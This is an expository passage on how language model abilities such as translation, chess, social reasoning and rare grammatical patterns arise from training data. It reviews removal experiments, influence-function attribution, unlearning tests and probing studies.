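The scores they list for the six translation directions average slightly more than the published figures, 10.3 without bilingual documents and 21.2 with the parallel ones restored, but the pattern is the same. Parallel documents restored most of the lost ability, while the far more numerous mixed documents restored little.

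By putting the parallel documents back as well as taking them out, the researchers ruled out the possibility that discarding 2 per cent of the corpus had worsened translation by damaging the models in some general way, for instance by removing a lot of well-written academic text. Restoring the parallel documents alone brought translation nearly back to its original level, and the models without bilingual documents did about as well as the others on most tests of reasoning and comprehension.

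### What a model can translate without examples

A score of 9.8 is poor but not zero. The model trained without bilingual English–German documents often answered in English when asked for German. When it did write German, it tended to give the gist and lose the details. In an example from Shao and colleagues, it translated "kids" in "He's a hero to his kids and his wife" as *Familie* ("family"), while the model trained on all the text correctly chose *Kinder*. In another sentence, the model trained without bilingual documents left out "immediately".

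The models' internal activity showed the same pattern. For 3,000 pairs of translated sentences, the researchers checked whether the activity for a sentence was closer to that for its translation than to that for any other sentence. In the middle layer, the translation was closest for 92.5 per cent of sentences without bilingual documents in the training data and 93.7 per cent with them. For single words, the figures were 55.1 per cent without and 68.7 per cent with. Next-token training on separate languages had evidently given the models a rough correspondence between whole sentences, but a less reliable one between words.

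One likely reason is that people write about the same world in every language. *Kinder* appears near the German words for school and parents, much as "children" appears near the English ones, and a model that uses the same weights for both languages can predict more text with fewer weights. Names, numbers and related words also help link the languages. They may make the sentence test easier than it looks, since a sentence that mentions Merkel and 2013 is easy to match with its translation.

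Translations that the filter missed probably also contributed to the 9.8 points. The filter classified whole sentences, so an English sentence explaining that *Hund* means "dog" could have passed as English. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that parallel documents matter than that a model can translate without any examples. It also covered only European languages in the Latin alphabet, which are easier to connect with English than Bengali is.

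### Pairing, order and forgetting

If a model learns translation from parallel text, it should matter whether a sentence is next to its translation. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, tested this with models of 1.1 billion weights. Most of the training text was English, and they added Indonesian and Chinese sentences with English translations. They trained one model with each foreign sentence beside its translation, and another on the same sentences with the English ones shuffled, so that each foreign sentence preceded an unrelated English one.

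Without examples in the prompt, the model with matching pairs scored 27.5 BLEU from Indonesian into English and 22.0 from English into Indonesian. The model with shuffled pairs scored 14.7 and 2.0. Both trained on the same amount of text, with the same vocabulary and subjects, so the difference came from the pairing. The researchers trained each model only once because of the high cost, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 22.0 versus 2.0.

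The models could learn a very narrow skill. Qorib and colleagues trained one model on sentence pairs in which the English always came before the Indonesian. It scored 44.2 from English into Indonesian but 0.07 in the opposite direction, worse than a model with no added translations. Someone who knew both languages could translate in either direction, but this model had apparently learned to continue English with Indonesian. Examples in the prompt didn't help it translate from Indonesian into English.

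When the parallel text came at the beginning of training, the model learned to translate from English into Chinese, then lost the ability completely once that text ran out. But the text that followed was 82 per cent English and only 0.12 per cent Chinese, so the model had lost almost all its Chinese text as well as its translation examples.

Experiments that Huang and colleagues published in October 2026 help to separate these two losses. They used English web documents and machine translations of them into French or Swahili. In ordinary training, a document and its translation are separate items that may appear far apart. Huang and colleagues joined the two into one sequence for the first 100 billion tokens, then went back to separate documents for another 20 billion. Translation kept improving after the joining stopped, while both languages were still in the text. This suggests that the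 Chinese model had forgotten so much partly because its later training text contained hardly any Chinese.

After 120 billion tokens, the English–French model trained in two stages scored 34.03 BLEU, compared with 19.25 for a model trained only on separate documents. The corresponding English–Swahili scores were 13.18 and 9.07. Joining the documents throughout training was less reliable. With this method, the English–French score fell to 0.24 at 80 billion tokens and had recovered only to 14.23 by 120 billion.

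### Planned and unplanned translation

The models trained on joined documents can translate partly because their developers arranged the text for that purpose, so the ability is engineered even though the training objective is to predict the next token. Qorib and colleagues note that the developers of some recent multilingual models, including Tower, also deliberately trained them on translations.

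In PaLM, the ability to translate seems to have been unplanned, and in that sense it emerged. Google chose a multilingual mixture of conversations, web pages and Wikipedia articles, which included some translations. Briakou and colleagues call these translations incidental, and nothing in their study suggests that anyone selected passages for them. But Post's phrase "on its own" leaves out that the ability still depended on examples of translation, written by people who had published the same text in two languages on one page.

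It is harder to tell how much PaLM's ability in Bengali depended on its 43,046 sentence pairs. The removal experiments make it likely that the pairs helped, but they only tested models with up to 8 billion weights, and their clearest results come from languages much closer to English than Bengali is.

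## Chess and the games OpenAI put in the training data

Mitchell could cite Google's own paper to show that PaLM had trained on Bengali. OpenAI had released no comparable account of its training text, so when one of its models turned out to play good chess in September 2023, users tried to infer why from how it played.

### The first games

The model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, continues a text instead of replying in a chat, so a user can give it the record of an unfinished chess game and let it supply the next move. Players write such records in Portable Game Notation, or PGN. For example, "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" means that White moved a pawn to the square e4, Black moved a pawn to e5, and White then moved a knight to f3.

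Slatton (2023) reported on Twitter that GPT-4 could not play chess. He then gave gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct a PGN record made to look like a grandmaster's game. The model beat level 4 of Stockfish, a chess engine, and lost to level 5. He estimated those levels at 1700 and 2000 Elo, and the model at about 1800.

Elo ratings predict results. If a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half, a player rated $R$ should average the following score against an opponent rated $R_i$:

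$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_i-R)/400}}$$

A player rated 1800 should average 0.64 against level 4 and 0.24 against level 5. A few games give only a rough rating, but another user soon ran 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4, and also estimated the model's rating at about 1800. In those games, 99.7 per cent of the model's 8,000 moves were legal.

Chat models did much worse. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated ChatGPT's strength at around 1000 Elo, even when prompted in chess notation. Its play tended to break down after 20 to 30 moves.

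### Likely moves and good moves

In *Playing chess with large language models*, Carlini (2023) connected gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to the chess website Lichess. The model made no illegal moves in at least a few thousand, but it did not always play to win. When Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move, the model brought out its own king, one of the worst possible replies. People who play the Bongcloud are seldom serious, and their opponents sometimes copy them, so the reply was a likely continuation of the text.

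Carlini also tested the model on puzzles taken from real games. For each position, he supplied either the players' actual moves or an absurd but legal sequence that led to the same position. The model did only half as well after the absurd sequences. It may have predicted weak moves because those sequences resembled the play of weak players, or it may have failed to track where the pieces were.

This result also counts against the suspicion that OpenAI had secretly connected the model to a chess engine, because an engine chooses its move from the position on the board and would have played equally well after either sequence. Another user tried Fischer Random, which shuffles the pieces on the back row, and the model suggested an illegal move on its second turn. Its skill evidently depended on the game resembling ordinary chess.

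### Dynomight's rival explanations

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight had 13 language models play Stockfish at its lowest setting. Gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was far better than the rest, according to *Something weird is happening with LLMs and chess by dynomight*, a discussion on LessWrong. Dynomight proposed four explanations:

- Large base models can play chess, but chat training destroys the ability.
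- OpenAI trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on more chess games.
- Some variants of the transformer, the network design that language models use, are better suited to chess.
- Different kinds of training text compete, so a model learns chess only if chess makes up enough of the total.

The first explanation looked weak, because other companies' base models played little better than their chat models. But one commenter objected that Dynomight had given the base models instructions, while such models work best when given text to continue.

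Further experiments showed that the prompt mattered a great deal. As Willison recounts in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, Dynomight got GPT-4o, a chat model, to play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The two most helpful changes were including three examples of a game record with a valid next move and having GPT-4o repeat all the moves so far before adding its own. The repetition made the chat reply resemble the game records that a model continues in pretraining. With both changes, GPT-4o beat gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in a game published on Lichess (2024) and lost to it in another two days later.

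Three examples can't teach a model chess, so GPT-4o must already have been able to play. Chat training, or the chat format, had hidden the ability. This explains much of the difference between OpenAI's own models, but not why open models remained so bad. According to Best of AI's summary of the same post (2024), Dynomight concluded that OpenAI trained its base models on more or better chess games.

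### The appendix of December 2023

Willison pointed out that OpenAI had already published evidence for this conclusion. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (December 2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, using chess puzzles as one test. They disclosed in an appendix that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN format, limited to games between players rated 1800 or higher.

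The rating limit suggests that somebody wanted good chess. Next-token training teaches a model to predict the moves in its text, whether good or bad, so leaving out weaker players should improve its play. GPT-4's chess ability was therefore at least partly engineered, through the choice of text. The motive is somewhat uncertain, since OpenAI did not explain why it used these games, and its staff might have adopted a collection that somebody else had already filtered. OpenAI also did not disclose how many games there were.

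The disclosure does not cover gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Burns and colleagues used models that shared GPT-4's pretraining data, and they specify that GPT-3.5 was not among them. The rating of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, about 1800, matches the 1800 minimum for the disclosed games, but this is weak evidence that it was trained on the same games, because the rating is approximate and a model that imitates players rated 1800 and above would not necessarily play at exactly 1800.

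There is better evidence that OpenAI trained other models on chess games. In *OpenAI seems to train on >1% chess*, Greenblatt (2023) prompted two of the company's completion models with only the marker that separates documents. A base model prompted this way should produce different kinds of document in roughly the proportions found in its training data. Greenblatt's code, *Fraction chess*, drew 6,400 samples and searched them for common chess moves such as "d4" and the symbol for castling. About 4 per cent of the samples from davinci-002 and 1 per cent of those from babbage-002 were chess games.

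Chess records are short, so their share of the training tokens was probably smaller. Greenblatt also notes that OpenAI might have added the games in a later round of training. Still, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct likely learned from a similar collection. This remains an inference because nobody outside OpenAI can retrain the model without the games, as researchers did with translations.

The disclosure also helps clarify the effect of model size. The models that Burns and colleagues tested shared a general design and training data, and the larger ones solved more puzzles before any extra training on chess. Size improved play when the training data included chess games, but the failure of large open models suggests that size could not replace those games.

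### The board inside Chess-GPT

Outsiders can test what a model learns from chess games by training a small one on nothing else. Branwen had already taught GPT-2 to write verse and folk tunes, and Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game* (2020) describes extending the method to chess. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen trained a model with 50 million weights on five million games, one character at a time, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. After a day on four graphics cards, it played at about 1300 Elo, and 99.8 per cent of its moves were legal. Another model reached 1500 after a few more days.

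This means that neither a special design nor an enormous model is needed to explain reasonable chess. Memorised games can't explain it either, because when Karvonen checked 100 of the model's games against its training data, every one differed from all the training games by the tenth turn.

The next-token objective rewards a model for keeping track of the board, because the position determines which moves can come next. "Nf3" is legal only if a knight can reach f3 without exposing its own king to capture. To test whether Chess-GPT kept track of the board, Karvonen trained a probe to classify each square from the model's activity, either as empty or as holding one of the twelve kinds of white and black piece. The probe was right for 99.2 per cent of squares. If its errors were independent, it would get all 64 squares right about 60 per cent of the time, since $0.992^{64} \approx 0.60$.

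The model recorded pieces as "mine" or "theirs", depending on whose turn it was, rather than as white or black. Karvonen suggests that this lets it use the same procedure to choose moves for both sides. Karvonen chose the games, so the ability to play was engineered, but the internal board emerged in training, without anyone specifying how it should record the pieces.

Chess-GPT also learned to represent the players' skill. A probe on the model could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050 with 89 per cent accuracy, compared with 66 per cent for a probe on a model with random weights. This gives some support to the idea that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played badly after absurd moves because it was predicting the moves of weak players.

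When Karvonen published these results, he had only early findings from experiments that altered the model's internal board, so it was not yet clear how much the model relied on that board. Another experiment suggests that such models also use shortcuts, such as reading a check from the notation instead of working it out from the position. PGN marks a check, a direct attack on the king, with a plus sign. Prince reports in a blog post that when researchers removed this sign, a similar model trained on about 16 million games had nearly a 40 per cent chance of predicting an illegal move.

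### Chess as a test of chat models

By 2025 many developers were training models to reason at length before answering, and chess became a way to test them. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that chose its legal moves at random. A model could ask for the current board and a list of legal moves, but it did not receive a record of the game. Reasoning models won 45.4 per cent of their games on average, and the others won 0.7 per cent. The other models failed mostly because they did not follow the instructions for making a move.

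One version of GPT-4o drew 27 of its 30 games against this opponent and won only one, although Dynomight had made GPT-4o play almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. A model trained on game records is best at continuing such records, which it can't do when a benchmark withholds them. The format also affected the reasoning model o4-mini. On its low setting, its score rose from 73.3 to 96.7 per cent, with wins counted as 1 and draws as a half, when the prompt included the board and legal moves so that the model no longer had to request them.

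Kolasani and colleagues also tested the strongest models against a chess engine. The best, OpenAI's o3 on its low setting, reached only 758 Elo. This score can't show that o3's training text contained little chess, because it measures only how well o3 played under these conditions.

### Models trained for chess

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, ChessLLM, specifically for chess and reported a rating of 1788, which they called professional level. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, recalculated the rating as 1530 from matches in which the model had up to ten attempts at each move.

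Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains such results. To support this, he trained KinGPT, a model with 25 million weights, on positions paired with their best moves. He then gave it and several larger models one attempt at each of a set of puzzles that require checkmate in one, two or three moves. The table shows how often each model found a correct move and how often its move was legal.

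| | Weights | Chess training | Correct (%) | Legal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 3 billion | No added chess | 1.2 | 19.3 |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | Games, puzzles and chess websites | 27.9 | 83.7 |
| KinGPT (engine games) | 25 million | 54,681 positions | 2.2 | 28.3 |
| KinGPT (puzzles) | 25 million | 13.3 million positions | 81.7 | 98.5 |

ChessGPT-Base is RedPajama with further training on chess, and is unrelated to Karvonen's Chess-GPT. KinGPT can only choose moves, but after training on puzzles it easily beat ChessGPT-Base at them. A high puzzle score is therefore poor evidence that a model understands chess more broadly.

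The results don't show that the larger models only match patterns. Tang removed the test positions from KinGPT's training puzzles, so even KinGPT had learned something that applied to new positions. The puzzle version of KinGPT also trained on about 240 times as many positions as the version trained on engine games, so the second version may have failed because it had too few examples, not because of the type of data.

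Tang also supplied chess knowledge from outside the model. A program checked each of RedPajama's moves with an engine, rejected bad ones and listed the legal alternatives, for up to ten attempts. With this help, RedPajama found a correct answer in 21.2 per cent of positions, up from 2.0 per cent with ten unaided attempts. Much of this gain could come from eliminating wrong moves. In a position with 30 legal moves and one solution, ten different random guesses would find the solution a third of the time.

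Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 8 billion weights. A separate chess network scored each move by the chance of winning after it. The models levelled off at solving 25 to 30 per cent of puzzles, while systems rated 1800 solve 66.5 per cent. Training the models first on 1,000 examples of o3's written reasoning did not help.

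Hwang and colleagues blame a lack of chess in pretraining. When they gave the original models a position and up to five moves, none ever wrote out the resulting position correctly. The test is demanding, since a single wrong character counts as failure, but Chess-GPT, a model at least 60 times smaller, had learned to track nearly every square from game records. The researchers did not pretrain a model on more chess and repeat the experiment, which would have tested their explanation directly.

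### How frontier models play in 2026

The strongest general-purpose models now play far better than o3 did. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) estimated ratings of 2071 for GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The earlier benchmark used different conditions, so the increase over o3's 758 is not an exact measure of progress.

Bhaskar and colleagues' own model, QUEEN, has about four billion weights and reached a rating of 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 in fast games on Lichess. They engineered this ability very directly. They connected a language model to a chess network that already played at a nearly superhuman level, and taught it to answer questions about the position from that network's internal activity. They then had it analyse the positions that its best moves led to, and trained it repeatedly on the resulting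 explanations.

The origin of the general-purpose models' skill is less clear. OpenAI and Google may have added chess games or rewarded good moves, or the models may be applying a broader reasoning ability to the chess in ordinary web text. A chess rating alone doesn't show which explanation is right. For GPT-4, two sentences about its training data settled the question.

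## Social reasoning traced to parts of the training text

Chess games are easy to recognise in a training set, so a short disclosure from OpenAI could explain a good deal about GPT-4's play. Social reasoning, the ability to work out what people want, feel or believe, isn't tied to a recognisable format, and almost any text about people might teach some of it. Researchers can investigate abilities like this with data attribution, a method for estimating which training documents made a given model output more or less likely.

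### How an influence function works

The most direct test of a document's effect would be to remove it, train the model again and see how much worse the answer becomes. Olmo 3's training text contains about 1.26 billion different documents, so testing each one would take 1.26 billion training runs. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

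$$I(z,q) = \nabla_\theta L(q)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here $z$ is a training document and $q$ is a query, such as a test question with its correct answer. $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the gradient of the loss on the document, the list of slopes that training uses to adjust the weights, and $\nabla_\theta L(q)$ is the same for the query. $H$, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average training loss curves as the weights change. In directions where it curves sharply, a single document can hardly move the weights, because moving them would raise the loss on the rest of the training text. Multiplying by the inverse, $H^{-1}$, reduces the estimated effect in those directions.

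Suppose a toy model has one weight, the gradient is −0.5 on the document and −2 on the query, and the curvature is 4. The influence is then −2 × ¼ × −0.5 = 0.25. The score is positive because training on the document moved the weight in a direction that also helped with the query. If there are $n$ training documents, removing this document would raise the loss on the query by about $0.25/n$. A negative score means the document made the correct answer less likely.

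For a model with seven billion weights, $H$ has about 49 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert, so researchers use approximations. One of these, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to 256 numbers for each part of the network and builds a much smaller substitute for $H$ from the compressed gradients. It also scales the gradients to the same length so a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate the results.

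Even the exact formula assumes that training ended at a minimum of the loss, which large models rarely reach. It also estimates the effect of only one document at a time. If thousands of documents contribute to the same skill, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, although removing them all might destroy the skill.

### Sorting Olmo 3's training text into 576 bins

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, used TrackStar to study the smaller Olmo 3 model. They considered the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret, so they averaged them over groups of similar documents:

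1. Classifiers labelled each web page and PDF with one of 24 topics, such as "social life", and one of 24 formats, such as "Q&A forum". Each combination of topic and format formed a bin, which made 576 bins.
2. The researchers drew up to 10,000 documents from each bin, for a total of 5.68 million.
3. They computed a gradient for each document with the base model, and an average gradient for each of four tests with a post-trained version.
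4. They averaged the influence scores in each bin and put them on a common scale for each test, where 0 is the average bin and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

The study tested social reasoning with SocialIQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. It tested scientific reasoning with ARC-Challenge, and knowledge of social science and STEM subjects with two parts of the MMLU benchmark. The whole study took about 37,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

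### The text that helped with social questions

Performance on SocialIQA depended on different text from performance on the other three tests. Across the 576 bins, SocialIQA's influence scores correlated at only 0.06 to 0.22 with those of the other tests, whose scores correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other. The text that supported knowledge of social science was evidently closer to the text that supported knowledge of physics than to the text that supported answering questions about people.

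The highest-scoring bin for SocialIQA was labeled literature and customer support. It contains short questions and answers like those in book clubs, averaging 245 words. It scored +16.0 for SocialIQA, but −7.3 for social science knowledge, −1.9 for scientific reasoning and −5.8 for STEM knowledge.

*How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's (Ai2) account of the study, reports that Olmo 3's answers on SocialIQA relied unusually heavily on narrative and interpersonal writing. But only ten of the 20 bins of training text with the highest scores for SocialIQA were conversational or personal. The other ten held material such as industrial documentation, tables and legal notices. Creative writing, the format that includes short stories and novel chapters, was close to neutral overall, so the study gives little support to the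 idea that the model learned about people from fiction.

The scores also measure how much the average document in a bin helped, not how much the whole bin contributed. The bin of book questions held about 34,000 documents, less than 0.01 per cent of the tokens. When Matlin and colleagues weighted the bins by size, the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA came from much bigger bins of technical text and tutorials.

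### Checking the scores by unlearning

An influence score predicts what would happen without a document. Matlin and colleagues tested these predictions by unlearning, which is further training that makes a model worse at predicting chosen documents while trying to preserve its performance on others. For each of the 24 topics, they had the base model unlearn the 200 documents with the highest influence on a test and, in a separate run, random documents from the same topic. They did this three times, giving 72 comparisons for each test. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the influential documents than when it unlearned the random ones.

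| | Median extra loss (percentage points) | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.30 to 2.20 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The method passed its test for only one of the four abilities, social reasoning, where the effect is small but unlikely to be due to chance. For scientific reasoning, the documents it identified as influential mattered slightly less than random ones, and the results for the other two abilities are weak or null.

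The size of the control is unclear. The paper's first version describes random sets as large as the influential ones, but the team's data page, HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), lists 1,000 random documents and 200 influential ones. A larger control should, if anything, have done more damage, so the discrepancy probably doesn't weaken the result for SocialIQA.

Unlearning is also weaker evidence than the retraining experiments on translation. Those experiments trained models from scratch without parallel text. Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model to reduce the influence of certain documents, and this may damage abilities it learned from other text.

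Matlin and colleagues found a much larger effect in a further experiment, which used questions about hints, social blunders and remarks that people don't mean literally. Unlearning text about social life lowered accuracy on these questions by 24 percentage points more than a control did (confidence interval 11 to 38 points). Unlearning science text had no clear effect. The influence scores had not predicted this result, since social life had only middling scores for this test. Across the 24 topics, the scores had almost no correlation with the damage from unlearning them.

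### Different maps for different models

In August 2026, Matlin and colleagues added results for two other open models. Comma was trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, and DCLM-Baseline on a collection called DataComp-LM. Unlearning influential documents again caused selective damage in both models, but the bins that mattered were specific to each model and its training text.

The finding about the bin of book questions therefore applies to Olmo 3, not to language models generally. Many kinds of text can probably teach social reasoning, and which kind helps most may depend on the rest of the model's training text.

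Influence scores also can't show why a document was in the training text. Matlin and colleagues took SocialIQA from the suite of tests for Olmo 3's base model, so the model's developers were measuring social reasoning and may have preferred training text that improved it. If they did, the ability was partly engineered, but the influence scores would look the same as if they hadn't.

### False-belief tests during training

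Attribution starts from a finished model, but researchers can also track how a social ability develops during training. They often use the false-belief test, in which the model reads a story where someone moves an object while another character is away, then answers a question about where the absent character will look for it.

Psychologists devised the false-belief test for children in the 1980s. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the early results with language models. Kosinski had a research assistant write 40 new stories, so that models could not have memorised them, and found that GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do. In one story Ullman used, a person finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and falsely believes it contains chocolate. Ullman then made small changes, such as making the bag transparent so that the person could see the popcorn, and GPT-3.5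 often failed to take them into account.

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, tested saved versions of Olmo 2 and of Pythia, an older family of open models. They used 192 short stories and compared the probabilities that a model gave to the object's first and last locations:

$$\log_2 \frac{p(\text{start})}{p(\text{end})}$$

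A positive value means the model predicts that the character will look in the first location. This prediction is correct if the character missed the move and wrong if the character saw it.

The Pythia models, which had trained on about a tenth as much text as the Olmo 2 models, performed at chance whatever their size. The smallest Olmo 2 model also performed at chance, despite its longer training. Only the Olmo 2 models with 7 billion and 13 billion weights improved, and they did so towards the end of the main stage of pretraining. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026), a separate study of Olmo 2, found above-chance results earlier, after 12.5 per cent of the training data, which was still about 25 times as much as the model needed to learn grammar.

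The wording of the last sentence made a large difference to the results. Some stories ended with words like "Dave thinks the book is in the", and others with "Dave looks for the book in the". The second ending tests belief tracking better because it doesn't mention what Dave thinks. After the main stage of pretraining, the two larger Olmo 2 models beat chance on false-belief stories only when the ending contained "thinks". With "looks for", they usually chose the object's real location. Post-training on example answers and preference pairs made the 13-billion-weight model much better at the "looks for" stories but hardly changed its results with "thinks".

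The ability was fragile. The word "thinks" made models more likely to choose the old location even when the character had seen the move. Rivière and colleagues also asked the largest model about the character who had moved the object and so always knew where it was. The model's answers still changed depending on what the other character knew.

One likely reason is that writers often use "thinks" when a belief may be wrong. Next-token training would teach a model this association whether or not the model tracks what each character has seen. The gain on "looks for" stories is harder to explain this way. It suggests that post-training can strengthen a social ability, but it doesn't show that anyone deliberately trained the model to reason about false beliefs. A developer could have improved this ability by accident while trying to get better answers to ordinary questions.

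### Attention heads traced to training samples

Influence functions can also trace parts of a model, as well as its answers, to training text. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) did this in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. If a text has mentioned "Ada Quill" once, an induction head makes "Quill" more likely the next time "Ada" appears. Researchers think these heads help models learn from examples in a prompt.

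Chen and colleagues replaced the loss on a test question with a score, $f$, for how well the head does its job. They also restricted the calculation to the head's own weights, $\theta_h$:

$$I_h(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_h} L(z)^\top\, H_h^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_h} f$$

The minus sign is needed because a good head has a high score, whereas a good answer has a low loss. A positive result means training on sample $z$ strengthens the head.

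The researchers worked with four Pythia models of 14 million to 160 million weights, small enough to retrain. They focused on the period of training when induction heads form. Removing the most influential samples, up to a tenth of the total, made the heads form later or more weakly, and repeating those samples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The researchers found similar results for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

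Many of the influential samples were highly repetitive. They included XML files with the same tags on every line, mathematical documents in the typesetting language LaTeX, database records, and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". Such text would plausibly teach a model to continue repeated patterns, but probably no one put it in the training data for that purpose.

However, the models eventually reached similar scores with or without the influential samples, so the heads did not come solely from a small set of documents. The heads began to strengthen even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the samples. Almost all text contains repetition, which gives a model many opportunities to form the heads, and the influential samples mainly affected how fast it did so.

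Developers could use this knowledge to engineer the process. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the influential samples and write code to generate more text like them. Adding that text made induction heads form sooner in every model size they tried. The same capability, produced by the same kind of head, can therefore emerge in one model and be partly engineered in another.

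### A controlled test of influence functions

Chen and colleagues could confirm their scores by retraining, but retraining a large model is rarely affordable. Sindlinger and colleagues instead tested influence functions on models small enough to retrain. They chose a property, such as the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, and identified the training sentences that contained it. They trained one model on all the text and another without those sentences, and checked that only the first had learned the property. They then tested whether influence functions would pick out the sentences they had removed.

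The models used the GPT-2 architecture and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The researchers ran the test on facts and points of grammar, using three approximations, including TrackStar. High-scoring sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the property itself. The number that contained it, and the ways the others were relevant, varied with the property, the model's size and the approximation.

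This fits earlier work that Sindlinger and colleagues review. In one study, TrackStar was worse than keyword search at finding documents that state a given fact. When researchers at Anthropic first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, the scores seemed to depend mostly on surface features of the text. A document with a similar sentence pattern can help a model predict an answer even if it doesn't contain the answer.

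In the social reasoning study, too, the high score may partly reflect a resemblance in style, because SocialIQA and much of the bin of book questions consist of short questions about people. The question-and-answer format alone can't explain the score, because the other three tests also consist of questions and had negative scores for that bin. Unlearning doesn't rule out a resemblance in style, since unlearning documents that share SocialIQA's style could also lower the model's score on the test. A stronger test would compare documents that match in style but differ in how much they reveal about people's motives.

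### Why the training text has to be public

The influence formula requires the gradient of each training document, so nobody can use it without the documents. This rules out most large models, including those whose weights are free to download. An outsider could calculate scores for a substitute collection of web pages, but could not be sure that the model had trained on them.

Simpler methods have the same requirement. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, counted how often each token followed a given piece of text in Pythia's training data:

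$$p(x_{k+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k) = \frac{\text{count}(x_1,\dots,x_{k+1})}{\text{count}(x_1,\dots,x_k)}$$

A model with the lowest possible training loss would reproduce these frequencies. Pythia's predictions matched them almost exactly for about 20 per cent of a sample balanced by length and frequency, so the counts alone could explain those predictions. The method doesn't work for text that never occurs in the training data, such as a new story about Dave and his book.

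Ai2 similarly says that experiments comparing how easily models unlearn common and rare facts are "effectively impossible" when the pretraining data are unknown. The companies behind Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT have their pretraining data and could run attribution studies themselves, but outsiders would depend on them to publish the results.

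## Skills tested after the examples were left out: a rare phrase pattern and Python

Influence scores are only estimates. A more reliable method is to remove the examples of a skill from the training text and train a new model from scratch, as researchers did with parallel text. If the new model still has the skill, it can't have memorised the skill from examples. This method requires either a way to find every example or training text older than the skill.

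Researchers who study language learning distinguish direct from indirect evidence. According to *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024), direct evidence for a grammatical pattern consists of sentences that use it, and indirect evidence consists of other sentences from which a learner can infer it. Removing the direct evidence from a model's training data shows how well it can learn the pattern from indirect evidence alone.

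### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers usually say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (Misra and Mahowald, 2024) tested whether a model could learn this pattern without reading any examples of it.

Misra and Mahowald used BabyLM, a collection of about 100 million words, which is closer to the amount of language a person encounters than to the trillions of tokens in a commercial model's training text. A search program found 2,448 examples of the pattern, about one in every 4,700 utterances. They trained some models on the whole collection and others on a version without those examples.

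The test consisted of 2,027 sentences that contained the pattern. People had rated all of them as clearly acceptable, and none of the phrases appeared in the training text. Each came with four faulty versions, which for this phrase would be "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The researchers scored each phrase $C$ as follows:

$$\text{score}(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\log\frac{p_m(C \mid \text{preceding words})}{p_u(C)}$$

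Here $p_m$ is the probability the model gives the phrase, $p_u$ is the phrase's probability based on word frequencies alone, and $|C|$ is the phrase's length. Dividing by $p_u$ prevents a phrase from scoring well just because its words are common. A model passed an item only if the correct phrase scored higher than all four faulty ones.

Models trained on the whole collection passed about 70 per cent of the items, and those trained without the examples passed 47 per cent. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25 per cent, treating the four comparisons as separate coin tosses. That is too low, because all four involve the same correct phrase, and a model that ranked the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20 per cent of the time. But 47 per cent is still well above that. Models that only count sequences of two or four words passed none of the items, so the result doesn't come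 from common word sequences.

The researchers also replaced the 2,448 examples with phrases in an order that English doesn't allow, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text passed 37 per cent of the items that tested the false pattern and about 43 per cent of those that tested the real one, even though they had never read the real one. The rest of the English text evidently led them towards the real pattern.

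The search program may have missed some examples. In the last hand-checked sample it found 17 out of 18, and at that rate it would have missed about 140 in the whole collection. To see whether a few hundred stray examples could matter, Misra and Mahowald changed 300 of the real examples to a false word order and trained again. The results hardly changed. This control is somewhat weak, because the other 2,148 examples still had the correct order, but it suggests that a few missed phrases are less likely to have produced the 47 per cent.

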